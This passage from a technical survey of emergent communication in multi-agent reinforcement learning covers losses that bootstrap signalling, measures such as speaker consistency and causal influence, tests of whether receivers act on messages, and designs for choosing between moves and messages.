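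The 0% for MNIST sums is surprising because a receiver that sees only its own digit has ten roughly equally likely sums to choose from. No single silent policy is clearly best, so the condition that makes silence stable does not hold. The entropy bonus cannot be the whole explanation either. Eccles and colleagues tried bonuses from 0 to 0.3 on both messages and moves, and no setting beat the score without communication. In Treasure Hunt they used no entropy bonus on messages, and 72% of the runs without the added losses still failed. Weak gradients seem to be enough to prevent communication from starting, at least within the length of these training runs.

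Eccles and colleagues also tested whether the receivers in Treasure Hunt acted on the messages. In two trained pairs, they replaced every message after the first 100 steps with the symbol most strongly associated with one particular tunnel. The receiver in a typical pair then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 steps with unaltered messages. In the best pair, the time fell from 85 steps to 41.

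### Which agent learns first

On the MNIST task, Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent stood to gain from the channel during training. They call the receiver the listener and the sender the speaker:

- Listener power is the reward of the best possible listener for the current speaker, minus the reward of the best listener without a channel.
- Speaker power is the reward of the best possible speaker for the current listener, minus the reward of a speaker that picks symbols at random.

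In the two-exit problem without the hatch, listener power equals |x| and speaker power equals |y|, which are half the sizes of the two gradients. With the hatch, listener power stays at zero until |x| exceeds 0.1.

Without either loss, speaker power and listener power both stayed low throughout training, so neither agent had much of a learning signal. With the signalling loss, listener power rose first and speaker power followed. With the listening loss, the order was reversed. Each loss thus strengthens the other agent's learning signal. The signalling loss makes the sender informative before it earns any reward for being so, which means the receiver can gain reward by responding. Once the receiver responds, the sender can improve its code from reward alone.

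An alternative that rewards the sender for influencing the receiver produced no good runs out of 50 on the MNIST task. Eccles and colleagues point out that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential messages may be unrelated to what the sender sees.

### Limits of the losses

Most policies that satisfy these losses are useless for the task. For example, a sender in Treasure Hunt could score well on the signalling loss by reporting its own position. The listening loss is riskier, because most ways of responding to messages do harm until the sender has a sensible code. Eccles and colleagues accept this because they intend the losses only to get the agents to use the channel, after which the agents can find a useful protocol from reward.

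Agents often find a poor protocol. In the typical Treasure Hunt pair, trained with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the episode reporting whether the treasure was there. When it sent the symbol for that tunnel, the treasure was there about 75% of the time. The other agent had to search the remaining three tunnels without help. The best pair had symbols associated with several tunnels, though less reliably.

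Such a protocol is a local optimum. Villanger and Bojesen describe the general pattern, in which a sender uses the same message for two different states and most attempts to separate them lower the reward at first, which drives the agents back to the shared message. Populations in evolutionary models get stuck in the same way. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) reports that replicator dynamics lead to partial communication from a significant portion of starting points.

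Random errors can free a population from a partial code. In the simulations in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, fewer populations ended up with partial codes when children made more mistakes in learning from their parents. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, prove that a finite population whose members copy the most successful agent, and very rarely mutate, spends almost all its time in the long run sharing an efficient language. But the theorem does not bound how long the population takes to get there, and training runs are finite. Mutation also occasionally gives one agent a different code, whereas an entropy bonus makes every message less informative all the time.

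Eccles and colleagues use two tasks, both fully cooperative and with only two agents. They warn that if the agents' interests diverge, a partner could exploit an agent that has learned to reveal its information or to act on the messages it receives.

### Continuous messages and recent work

Villanger and Bojesen extended positive signalling to messages made of real numbers, for which counting how often each symbol occurs is not an option. They treat each component of a message as a point on a circle and penalise pairs of messages that lie too close together:

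ℓ(m, m′) = max(λ₂ − λ₁ d(m, m′), 0)

Here d is the distance between the two messages, so the penalty applies only to pairs closer than λ₂/λ₁. The penalty, averaged over a batch, spreads the messages across the available space.

One of their tests was Sequence Guess, in which one agent knows a sequence of three letters and has to guide its partner towards it. The table shows the score from each run's best batch, averaged over 30 runs, when no gradients passed between the agents. The best possible score is 1.

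| Messages | Reward only | Signalling loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.897 |
| Discrete | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.782 |

With discrete symbols, the signalling loss alone did worse than reward alone. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that reward helps the sender choose what to include when it cannot fit everything into one message. In their other task, agents negotiate how to divide a set of items. This task has something like the hatch, because agents can score about 0.92 without communicating. Training on it was unstable, and runs switched back and forth between helpful and unhelpful protocols.

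More recent work has tried to start communication without relying on reward. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) models a large population whose members learn which signals go with which meanings. If they learn from feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, communication emerges from a silent start only when the number of meanings is below 1/(λα), where λ is the rate of forgetting and α reflects how much variation in signals the agents expect. With more meanings, most early attempts fail, and chance associations die out before they spread. Without feedback, this limit does not apply, and communication can start from small differences between individuals, provided that partners already have similar expectations about the likely topic.

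*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also avoids learning messages from reward. It treats the group as a single statistical model of the world, and agents learn to communicate as part of inferring what that model should contain.

Liu (2025) argues in *AI Mother Tongue* that agents with a learned codebook of symbols do not need extra losses. However, a learned codebook was not enough in one of the robot tasks in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026). Agents that started from scratch had a success rate of 0.562, compared with 0.857 when the receiver had already learned to respond to a hand-written code.

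## Messages that track actions but influence nobody

Agents can also appear to use a channel when they are not communicating. In 2019, Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages helped predict their own next moves, but changing a message almost never changed what the other agent did. These agents were communicating according to several measures then in use, because those measures look only at the sender's behaviour. The correlation arose mainly because one network computed both messages and environment actions, so this study is the clearest case for giving messages their own parameters.

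### Games with random payoffs

In each round, two agents play a matrix game, each with its own payoff table. Lowe and colleagues used games with two, four or eight actions per agent. They drew every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so the agents' interests agree in some rounds and conflict in others. Both agents see both tables. Before acting, each sends the other one symbol, chosen from 4, 6 or 10 depending on the size of the game. Neither agent has any memory of earlier rounds.

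The payoffs were changed every round to give the agents a reason to communicate. When payoffs stayed fixed throughout training, the agents each settled on one action or, if their interests were opposed, cycled through actions. In both cases, their messages were almost unrelated to what they did. Random payoffs make the other agent's move harder to guess, so an honest announcement of that move might help.

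The agents learned by REINFORCE. Both of their output layers, which sat on one shared network, were linear.

### Three measures of communication

Speaker consistency, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The researcher estimates the probabilities by counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. In a 2×2 game, the result ranges from 0, if the message is unrelated to the action, to log 2 (about 0.69), if the message fully reveals the action. Speaker consistency measures only positive signalling, because the formula doesn't include the other agent's behaviour.

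Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula with one agent's message and the other agent's action. It is a measure of positive listening, but it can miss a listener whose response depends on the situation. Suppose half of the rounds reward the agents for choosing the same action and half for choosing different ones. Agent 1 picks A or B at random and announces it truthfully, and agent 2 gives the best response:

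| What the round rewards | Agent 1's message | Agent 2's action |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | "A" | A |
| Same action | "B" | B |
| Different actions | "A" | B |
| Different actions | "B" | A |

Agent 2 relies on the message in every round. Averaged over rounds, though, it takes each action half the time, whether the message is "A" or "B". All four combinations of message and action have probability ¼, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

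Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed a third measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), which they compute separately within each game. The researcher holds the payoff tables fixed, feeds each possible symbol to the receiver in turn and records how its action probabilities change. Averaged over T games,

CIC = (1/T) Σₜ Σₘ Σₐ pₜ(m) π(a | oₜ, m) log [ π(a | oₜ, m) / pₜ(a) ]

Here oₜ is what the receiver observes in game t, pₜ(m) is the probability that the sender transmits m in that game, and pₜ(a) is the receiver's probability of action a averaged over the sender's messages. In the example above, CIC is log 2, the highest possible value for two actions.

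The formula can also miss real influence. If the sender always transmits the same symbol in a given situation, pₜ(m) is 1 for that symbol and the logarithm is zero, even if the receiver would respond very differently to another symbol. A team with a perfect code for the two-exit problem would therefore score zero. Weighting all symbols equally, regardless of how likely the sender is to send each one, avoids this.

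### What the measures showed

The measures of signalling indicated that the agents had learned to communicate. Their speaker consistency in 2×2 games was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 for agents that sent random messages. They also used each symbol more consistently for particular inputs and chose symbols less randomly. Plots of the learned policies showed one agent clearly signalling its next action.

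A value of 0.2 is not small. A two-symbol code would reach it by matching the next move about 81% of the time.

The CIC results were very different, but the published values probably need adjusting. Mutual information is zero when the message has no effect, yet the paper lists minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols. The calculation seems to add log M for M symbols, perhaps because of how it normalises the probabilities, so only the excess over log M measures influence.

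| Game | Symbols (M) | log M | Average CIC | Excess | Games with CIC within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

Without the correction, a CIC of 2.303 would suggest very strong influence, but it actually indicates none. In 2×2 games the excess is about 3% of its maximum of 0.69. The blind spot for predictable senders cannot explain a figure this low, because the senders still chose quite randomly within each game (their entropy averaged 1.116 out of a possible 1.386). Messages had some effect in roughly one 2×2 game in ten, but almost none in the larger games.

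### Where the correlation came from

Lowe and colleagues then trained three altered versions of the agents. In the scrambled version, each agent still produced a message, but both agents received random symbols instead, so no message could affect anything. In the second, the message head kept its random starting weights. In the third, a separate network produced the messages. The table gives the speaker consistency of each version.

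| Version | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message head | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference, so usefulness does not explain why they came to track actions. Leaving the message head untrained also made little difference. Only the separate network removed most of the correlation between messages and actions, which suggests that the shared layers caused it.

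To choose an action with a linear output layer, the network has to place games that call for different actions in different regions of its last hidden layer. Lowe and colleagues saw these regions when they plotted the hidden activations for 100 games, but not in the separate message network. A message head on the shared layer receives inputs that training has already sorted by intended action, so almost any weights will make some symbols more likely in one region and other symbols more likely in another.

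The effect can be strong. Suppose the hidden layer is a single number f, which is +1 when the agent is about to play A and −1 when it is about to play B. The message head multiplies f by a fixed weight for each of four symbols, say 1, 0.3, −0.3 and −1, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax (the exponential of each score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials). The agent then sends the first symbol 53% of the time before playing A and 7% of the time before playing B. If it plays A and B equally often, its speaker consistency is 0.21, even though the weights are untrained and there need not be a receiver.

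### Why the other agent ignored the messages

The messages hinted at the sender's next move, but the agents ignored them because the payoff tables already contained the same information. Lowe and colleagues found this by training probes, small models that predict an agent's action from the information available to its partner. Removing the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy.

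The set-up makes this almost unavoidable. As long as an agent's moves do not depend on the messages, its message and its action are two separate random draws based on the same tables. A partner that knows how the agent responds to those tables learns nothing more from the message. The message would become informative only if the agent began to do what it announced, and the agent would gain from that only if its partner responded. This is another joint exploration problem, although here the messages look informative from the start.

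It also limits what we can conclude from the study about listening. In the two-exit problem, agents that ignore the symbols lose half of the available reward. In the matrix games, neither agent has private information about the payoffs, so the channel has little to carry. It is not very surprising that the channel went unused, but it is surprising how much it appeared to be used.

### How far the result goes

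With separate networks, speaker consistency in the 8×8 games was 0.020, about what random messages score. In the 4×4 games it was still 0.124, with a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.008 for random messages, so Lowe and colleagues overstate the 4×4 result when they write that speaker consistency "completely disappears". One likely reason for the remaining consistency is that both networks read the same tables, so messages and actions that depend on the tables can be correlated. In a second experiment, which used a different training algorithm and gave the agents a memory of the last five rounds, the separate network scored at most 0.019 in games of any size.

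Lowe and colleagues conjecture that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, as they often do, but they explicitly do not claim that this specific case will be common. They aimed to show that a measure of signalling can be high for reasons unrelated to communication.

Using a separate network for messages removed a false sign of communication but did not make the agents communicate. In 2×2 games, the average reward was 1.43 by default, 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.41 with a separate message network. These differences are well within the margin of error, and the larger games showed the same pattern.

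In other tasks, messages that track the sender's actions might be a useful start. If those actions depend on something only the sender can see, shared layers would make its untrained messages depend on that information too, and the receiver could gain by responding to them. Eccles and colleagues needed an extra loss to produce this effect. The matrix games cannot test this possibility because both agents see everything.

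### Why deleting the messages is a poor test

Lowe and colleagues warn against testing a trained team's communication by switching the channel off and checking whether the reward falls. Neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those seen in training, and a blank message may be such an input. The reward could therefore fall even if the messages never carried any information.

Imagine a receiver that already knows the right action from its own observation z, which is +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. Networks usually receive a symbol as a list of zeros with a single one, so that with two symbols the inputs m₀ and m₁ always add up to 1. Suppose the receiver has learned to play A whenever

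z + 2(m₀ + m₁) − 2 > 0

With either symbol, the message term cancels the −2, so the receiver always acts correctly. If the researcher replaces the message with zeros, the left side is −1 or −3, and the receiver always plays B. With A and B equally often right, its success rate falls from 100% to 50%, although no message ever influenced it. Swapping one symbol for the other would leave its behaviour unchanged, correctly showing that the messages have no influence.

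The paper's definition of positive listening also has this weakness, because it compares a message with a blank one. CIC is safer because it compares messages with each other.

*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) trains agents to decide both with and without messages, so having no message is a familiar situation for them. It also counts how often an agent corrects a wrong decision after messages arrive. Because the count includes only improvements, it would miss messages that turn right decisions into wrong ones.

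Inspecting the weights that connect incoming messages to the receiver's network is also not enough to show that the receiver is listening. If these weights are all zero, the receiver cannot be listening. But in the matrix games, where the agents mostly ignored the messages, the weights were about as large as those for the payoffs. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) cites growing message weights as evidence of listening, though it also reports CIC, which is much better evidence.

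### Testing a channel properly

A sound test is to train the same algorithm from scratch with and without communication and compare the rewards. The version without communication should ideally keep the channel but fill it with zeros or random symbols, so that the networks have the same size. A clear gain is strong evidence that the channel helps, but the absence of a gain is weaker evidence against communication, because agents sometimes do equally well by settling on a convention that needs no messages. Both versions must use the same algorithm, because if two different algorithms both have a channel, the better one may just have learned better moves.

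The next step is to intervene on both sides of the channel. Changing what the sender observes, with everything else fixed, shows whether its messages depend on that observation. Changing the message shows whether the receiver acts on it. Checking every symbol at every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation, so Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the receiver's behaviour for several steps. Averages can also mislead. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (2024) describes agents that use their channel only sparsely, and one decisive message in an episode of hundreds of steps would barely change an average over all steps.

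Scrambled messages can serve as a control both during and after training. Scrambling them throughout training shows how much speaker consistency arises when communication is impossible. In the matrix games, speaker consistency was as high with scrambling as without it. Shuffling messages after training, so that a receiver gets a real message from another episode, shows whether a trained team relies on their content. Unlike a blank message, a shuffled one could have appeared in training. But it can still contradict the receiver's own observations in ways that never occurred in training, which is another reason to compare rewards as well.

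Influence alone does not make communication useful. In the two-exit problem, a receiver that always follows random symbols is strongly influenced but finds the open exit only half the time. CIC also cannot distinguish a receiver that weighed a message and rejected it from one that never considered it. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC rewards following orders and overlooks an agent's ability to assess or reject what it hears. This is only partly right, because CIC holds the situation fixed and so does register a receiver that obeys in some situations and refuses in others.

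Researchers also train agents on these measures, through losses such as those of Eccles and colleagues or through rewards for influencing others. Agents trained to score well on one measure need a different test, because they may have learned to raise the score without communicating.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More papers use terms such as "positive listening" than test for what they describe. Garrido-Merchán defines positive listening as a causal effect of messages on actions, but Wittner finds that existing work mainly evaluates communication by task performance, such as reward or learning speed. Peters also says that the field has no standard way to evaluate learned languages.

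*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that its agents learned "genuine" signalling and listening. The agents search a grid for prey and communicate over a simulated radio link that loses some messages. With communication, the average reward rose from −2.55 to −1.11, which is good evidence that the channel helped if the two versions differed in nothing else. The other evidence is weaker. In one sample episode, an agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and a blind teammate turns towards it at the next step. Replaying that step with a different message would have shown whether the message caused the turn.

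Hu and Krishnamachari measure signalling with a different quantity that they also call "speaker consistency", which is how similar the message vectors are when agents first see the prey. But their network computes each message from the same hidden state it uses to value actions, and all agents share its parameters. Similar situations would therefore tend to produce similar messages even if no agent read them, as in the matrix games. The experiments include no scrambled-message control that could rule this out.

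Other recent work comes closer to the full procedure. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares its agents with others trained without communication, then replaces the trained agents' messages with random values and, separately, with zeros. Performance dropped significantly in both cases. The test with random values matters most, because a drop with zeros alone could occur just because the agents are unfamiliar with blank messages. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) changes an agent's state to see whether its message changes, replaces incoming messages with a silence symbol, and pairs mismatched agents as another control.

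*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) trains many agents to find paths without colliding. Shuffling the messages among the trained agents made large teams perform much worse. The paper cautions that this test shows what the trained policies rely on, not how well agents could do if they were retrained without that information. The same limit applies to every test of this kind.

The most complete example is a robot version of the two-exit problem. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026), in *Latent Telepathy*, place a hazard in one of two corridors, where a stationary scout can see it and a navigator cannot. The scout sends a compressed version of its camera image, produced by a network that stays fixed, so only the navigator has to learn. Navigators trained with these messages chose the safe corridor 99.7% of the time, compared with 49.6% for navigators trained with zeros in their place. Wang and colleagues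 then froze three trained navigators and altered the messages:

| Message during the test | Safe corridor chosen |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% |
| Content replaced with zeros | 50.7% |
| Real message from another environment | 49.2% |
| Random noise of matching scale | 45.8% |

All three alterations reduced the navigators' performance to about chance, so the result does not depend on how they react to a blank message. In an earlier grid version, the same tests disrupted 10 of the 12 successful policies. The other two had a working channel but did not need the messages, because they had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if they found the hazard.

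*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an even wider set of controls, though its agents do not learn their messages by reinforcement. It tests messages from other questions, zeros, random values with matching statistics, and an agent's own message fed back to it. The last control checks whether meaningful input through the channel helps regardless of which agent produced it.

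Wang and colleagues also found a case in which a simple test of influence would be misleading. In a version where the navigator controlled its speed and direction continuously, they gave it a perfect one-bit message identifying the blocked corridor. Flipping the bit changed the navigator's average sideways command by 2.69 standard deviations, and its success rate fell from 100% to 41%. Yet it entered the same corridor in every episode, regardless of the bit's value or the hazard's location. It had almost never tried the other corridor during training, so it had no experience from which to learn what the message was for. Detecting this failure requires measuring which corridor the navigator chooses, not just its next command.

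## Choosing between moving and speaking: combined and separate action spaces

An agent that can both move and send messages needs a rule for choosing what to do at each step. It may choose a move and a message as a pair, choose each separately, or pick only one of the two. These designs differ in how much the agent has to learn and in what it gives up by speaking. For an agent with 5 moves and 20 messages, they compare as follows:

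| Design | What the network outputs | Number of outputs | Can the agent move and speak in the same step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | one value for each pair of a move and a message | 5 × 20 = 100 | yes |
| Separate outputs | one value for each move and one for each message | 5 + 20 = 25 | yes |
| Single list | one value for each option, whether move or message | 5 + 20 = 25 | no |

A network with joint actions can learn that a message is useful only alongside a particular move, but it needs more experience than one with separate outputs. If going north earns a reward whatever the agent transmits, the joint network still has to learn the value of twenty outputs for going north, one per message, although its shared hidden layers let it generalize to some extent between them. An agent that picks at random tries any given pair of move and message once in 100 steps on average. With separate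 outputs, it tries each move once in 5 steps and each message once in 20.

The gap widens if the agent can send each partner a different message. *Learning Translations* (2024) describes the usual set of messages as a product of one-way channels, one for each recipient. With 20 symbols and three recipients, there are 8,000 combinations of messages, and pairing each with one of five moves gives 40,000 actions. Separate outputs for the moves and for each channel would need only 65 values in total.

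### How RIAL splits its Q-values

RIAL, the 2016 method in which agents learn their messages from reward, uses separate outputs for moves and messages. With a set of moves U and a set of messages M, a network that valued every pair would need |U| × |M| outputs. To avoid this, Foerster and colleagues split the network's Q-values into Q_u, which has a value for each move, and Q_m, which has a value for each message. Both sets come from the last layer of the same network. Apart from occasional random choices, the agent takes the move with the highest Q_u and the message with the highest Q_m, so it never has to search through the pairs.

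The split loses nothing if the value of a pair is a sum of two parts:

Q(h, u, m) = f(h, u) + g(h, m)

The best move and the best message then make up the best pair. This is often a fair approximation, since the move affects the world and the message affects a partner. It fails when the value of a message depends on the move that goes with it. Suppose two agents score 1 if they leave by the same exit and 0 otherwise, and the partner always goes where the message tells it to:

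| Agent's move | Message "left" | Message "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

If the agent starts by choosing both at random, each move and each message is worth ½ on average. These values give the agent no reason to change either output, so it has a joint exploration problem between its own two outputs. If each pair of move and message were a single action, the agent would soon learn that two pairs are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

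RIAL partly remedies this by giving the network the agent's previous move and previous message as inputs at each step. An agent can therefore announce an exit at one step and take that exit at the next. Foerster and colleagues added these inputs for a different reason, to help agents cope with seeing only part of the environment, and found them essential for performance.

A protocol can still be hard to find when the network has fewer outputs. One test of RIAL was a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch, which is a one-bit message to the next visitor, and can also declare that every prisoner has visited the room. The team scores 1 if the declaration is true and −1 if it is false. With three prisoners, every version of RIAL found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL did no better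 than agents without communication unless the prisoners shared one network.

A prisoner in the room has only four pairs to choose from, but choosing is difficult because the right pair can depend on everything the prisoner has seen so far. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible deterministic policies. Splitting the Q-values does not reduce that number, because separate outputs can still produce any of these policies.

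### When the message cannot match the move

The main objection to separate outputs concerns agents that choose at random. If the agent draws its move and its message independently, the probability of a pair is

π(u, m | h) = π_U(u | h) × π_M(m | h)

Suppose it goes left with probability p and announces "left" with probability q. Its announcement is true with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is ½, this equals ½ for every value of q, so an agent that goes left or right with equal probability announces its move truthfully half the time, however it chooses its messages. If it goes left 70% of the time, it can be truthful at most 70% of the time, which it achieves by announcing "left" at every step. But a message that never changes carries no information.

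The agent can avoid this by drawing the move first and then choosing a message that depends on it:

π(u, m | h) = π_U(u | h) × π_M(m | h, u)

Policies that choose in sequence like this are called autoregressive, and they can represent any distribution over move-message pairs. The network still needs only 25 outputs, because the chosen move becomes another input to the message head. Ahilan and Dayan suggest such policies for their own method, in which a replacement message may otherwise contradict the stored move.

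Agents can also communicate before they act. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026), each step has a communication action followed by a control action, the paper's term for an environment action. Agents update what they know between the two, so an agent can take account of what it has just shared when it acts.

In a fully cooperative task, keeping the move and message outputs independent doesn't lower the best achievable return. A finite Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy. Under such a policy, each agent's history determines both its move and its message, so the two match whenever they need to. The restriction matters more against an opponent, who can exploit predictable behaviour.

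Suppose two attackers must enter by the same door, and a defender can guard only one of the two doors. One attacker, the leader, goes first and can send its partner a private message. If the leader picks a door at random and names it truthfully, the attackers succeed half the time. If its move and message are independent, they succeed at most a quarter of the time against a defender that knows their policy, because they also have to pick the same door by luck. If the leader had time to send a message before moving, it could name a door at random and then enter that door, provided it remembered the message.

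Choosing the move and message independently also makes training noisier, even in cooperative tasks. Suppose an agent has 5 moves and 20 messages, its preferred message names its preferred move, and each output explores separately with ε = 0.05. The message then matches the move in about 91% of steps, compared with about 95% if the message depends on the move already drawn. A receiver just starting to learn the code therefore gets nearly twice as many false messages when the outputs are independent.

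### Why a single list discourages messages

When moves and messages share a single list of actions, an agent chooses either a move or a message at each step, so the two cannot contradict each other within a step. But sending a message then means giving up a move, and early in training the agent usually chooses the move.

In the two-exit problem, suppose the sender can either turn the crank for a reward of 0.1 or transmit a symbol. Transmitting the right symbol earns more than turning the crank only if the receiver follows it more than 60% of the time. An untrained receiver follows it about half the time, so the sender learns to keep turning the crank. This is sensible given the receiver's current behaviour, even though one informative symbol would eventually raise the team's return by 0.4.

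Once the sender prefers the crank, the receiver has little to learn from. With 5 moves, 20 messages and ε = 0.05, an agent that prefers to move sends a message in 4% of steps and any particular symbol in 0.2%. These symbols are chosen at random, so they carry no information about which exit is open.

Exploring messages also leaves fewer steps for exploring moves. At the start of training, when the agent picks uniformly from the list, 20 of its 25 options are messages, so it moves in only one step out of five. If the designer enlarges the vocabulary to 95 symbols, the agent moves in only one step out of twenty, so it takes longer to learn to walk across a room.

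The reward for a message also arrives later than the reward for a move. The crank gives a reward immediately, but a symbol leads to one only after the receiver has observed it, acted on it and perhaps walked to an exit. By then, the sender may have taken many other actions that could equally have caused the reward. Separate outputs do not remove this delay, but they let the sender keep transmitting during it.

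A single list can still work if agents don't have to invent a code. *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2024) gives each robot in a mapping team ten actions: eight directions of movement, staying still and communicating. When robots communicate, they merge their maps with those of others in range, including robots they can reach only through other robots. The content of the communication is fixed in advance, so the robots only have to learn when merging maps is worth giving up a move. The reward functions also take communication into account, so the robots don't have to rely on a delayed reward to learn its value.

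### Finding a phone booth

The phone-booth maze of Lo and colleagues is a harder case. It works like the two-exit problem, except that a message reaches the receiver only if both agents are in working phone booths. The sender can move in four directions, do nothing, or send one of two hints. In the main version, the sender's room also contains two decoy booths, and an episode ends after 20 steps.

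The right exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing averages 0.25. To do better, both agents must reach the booths, the sender must give different hints for different exits, and the receiver must respond to the hints correctly. None of these steps increases the reward without the others.

Lo and colleagues therefore split training into two stages, which they call cheap talk discovery and cheap talk utilization. In the discovery stage, the agents learn to reach the channel without agreeing on what the hints mean. They receive an extra reward based on the mutual information between the sender's action A¹ and the receiver's next observation O²:

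R′ = R + β I(A¹; O²)

The algorithm calculates the mutual information by using the simulator to find what the receiver would observe after each action the sender could take. Outside a working booth, the receiver observes the same thing whatever the sender does, so the mutual information is zero. Inside one, each hint changes the observation. If the sender's seven actions are equally likely and the receiver's message display stays at 0 unless a hint arrives, the mutual information is about 0.80. The sender therefore has a reason to go to the booth before any agent has learned to use it.

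Once the sender reaches the booth, this reward does not encourage it to speak. The reward is calculated over every available action, so the sender earns the same bonus for standing idle as for sending a hint. Lo and colleagues therefore add a loss term that depends on the sender's actual policy and favours the use of both hints. They also train with off-belief learning, which stops agents from reading meanings into each other's actions. By the end of this stage, the sender uses the two hints equally often, whichever exit is correct. In the utilization stage, the agents switch to DIAL and develop a code.

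With the two-stage method, the sender learned to reach the working booth in the fewest possible steps, and the receiver waited in its booth for a hint and then walked to the correct exit. With five other methods, including independent Q-learning and two that use central information during training, the sender never reached the working booth within the 20 steps. All five ended with a reward of 0.25, the same as guessing, while the two-stage method scored significantly higher, averaged over four runs. Removing either the mutual-information terms or DIAL reduced its reward to the guessing level.

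A simpler bonus, given whenever both agents stood in working booths, also brought them there. But it taught them to prefer any action that kept them there, whether a move or a hint. It also didn't distinguish good channels from poor ones. In a maze with a perfect booth, one that carried a penalty, and a nearer one that dropped some messages, agents trained with the simple bonus kept going to the nearer one. Agents trained with the mutual-information reward preferred the perfect booth, though less clearly when the nearer one lost only 10% of messages.

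These results show that ordinary exploration can fail completely when a channel is hard to reach, but not how much of the failure comes from making the sender choose between moving and sending a hint, because no experiment allowed both in the same step. The comparison also favours the new method, since its reward uses the simulator to identify where the channel works and the other methods did not have this information. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator and an exact model of what agents should believe, and that they chose when to switch stages by trial and error.

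### The case for making an agent give up a move

Agents may never start communicating if sending a message means giving up a move, so a designer might prefer to let them do both at once. But agents then over-communicate, sending far more than the task requires. Kalinowska and colleagues compared two remedies, penalizing the speaker for each message and making the listener give up a move to request one.

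Their main test is a T-maze with two junctions and a target in one of four corners, nine moves from the start. The speaker sees the whole maze and can send one of five symbols, including a null symbol that counts as silence. The listener sees either the three squares ahead or nothing. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the target within 100 steps. When there was no penalty for sending messages, the agents solved the maze but sent a message at every step.

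When the listener had to stay in place to receive a hint, it learned to ask only when it needed help. A listener with a partial view and no memory needs two hints, one at each junction, and asked 2.06 times per episode on average. A listener with neither view nor memory needs a hint before each of its nine moves, and asked 9.76 times on average.

Penalizing messages worked less well. Kalinowska and colleagues tried fixed penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each non-null symbol, and very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. At the highest penalty, nine messages would subtract 0.9 from a reward of 1. But even small penalties discouraged speakers from trying out symbols early in training, an effect that Lőrincz and colleagues also describe.

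Asking probably succeeded where penalties failed because it barely lowers the reward while the pair is still failing to reach the target. Waiting for a hint lowers the reward only by delaying it, whereas a penalty is deducted for every symbol, even if the listener has no idea what it means. The size of the reduction does not explain the difference, since a step spent asking lowers a successful pair's reward by about 1%, as much as the smallest penalty.

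Kalinowska and colleagues also tried penalizing messages gradually, starting with no penalty and raising it in stages as the agents' success rate improved. The agents then solved the maze as reliably as they did without a penalty, but they sent only slightly fewer messages and seldom changed their code once it worked.

One reason may be that the speaker and listener must both change for the speaker to cut back. If a penalised speaker falls silent in a corridor, the listener receives the null symbol and may not have learned to keep walking in response. The speaker therefore loses reward by going quiet unless the listener changes too, which is another joint exploration problem. A listener that asks for hints can cut back alone, by walking on instead of stopping.

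Hints were also most useful just before the listener acted on them. Even when the listener had a memory and could have asked at any point, it mostly waited until it reached a junction. In a separate comparison, the speaker had to choose its message at the start of the episode, and the listener saw that same message at every step. With a one-symbol message, even the best pairs needed at least 12 steps to reach the target instead of 9. When the listener uses a hint immediately, fewer steps separate it from the reward, which may make it easier for both agents to learn how useful the hint was.

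The main limit of the experiment is that only the listener had to choose between moving and communicating. The speaker was not in the maze and could only send messages, so it never had to decide whether a message was worth giving up a move. That decision is probably harder than the listener's, because a listener at a junction can see that it lacks information, whereas a speaker has to judge what its partner doesn't know. In some of the other mazes, listeners that had to ask also took slightly longer routes than those that received messages without asking. Kalinowska and colleagues propose an experiment in which both agents can move and communicate.

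### Deciding only whether to speak

The T-maze avoids most of the problems of a single list because only the listener's request for a hint competes with moving, and deciding whether to communicate is a much smaller problem than deciding what to say. The listener has five options, and the speaker chooses the content of the hint from a separate list. Calzolari's mapping robots similarly have one entry for communicating and no choice of content.

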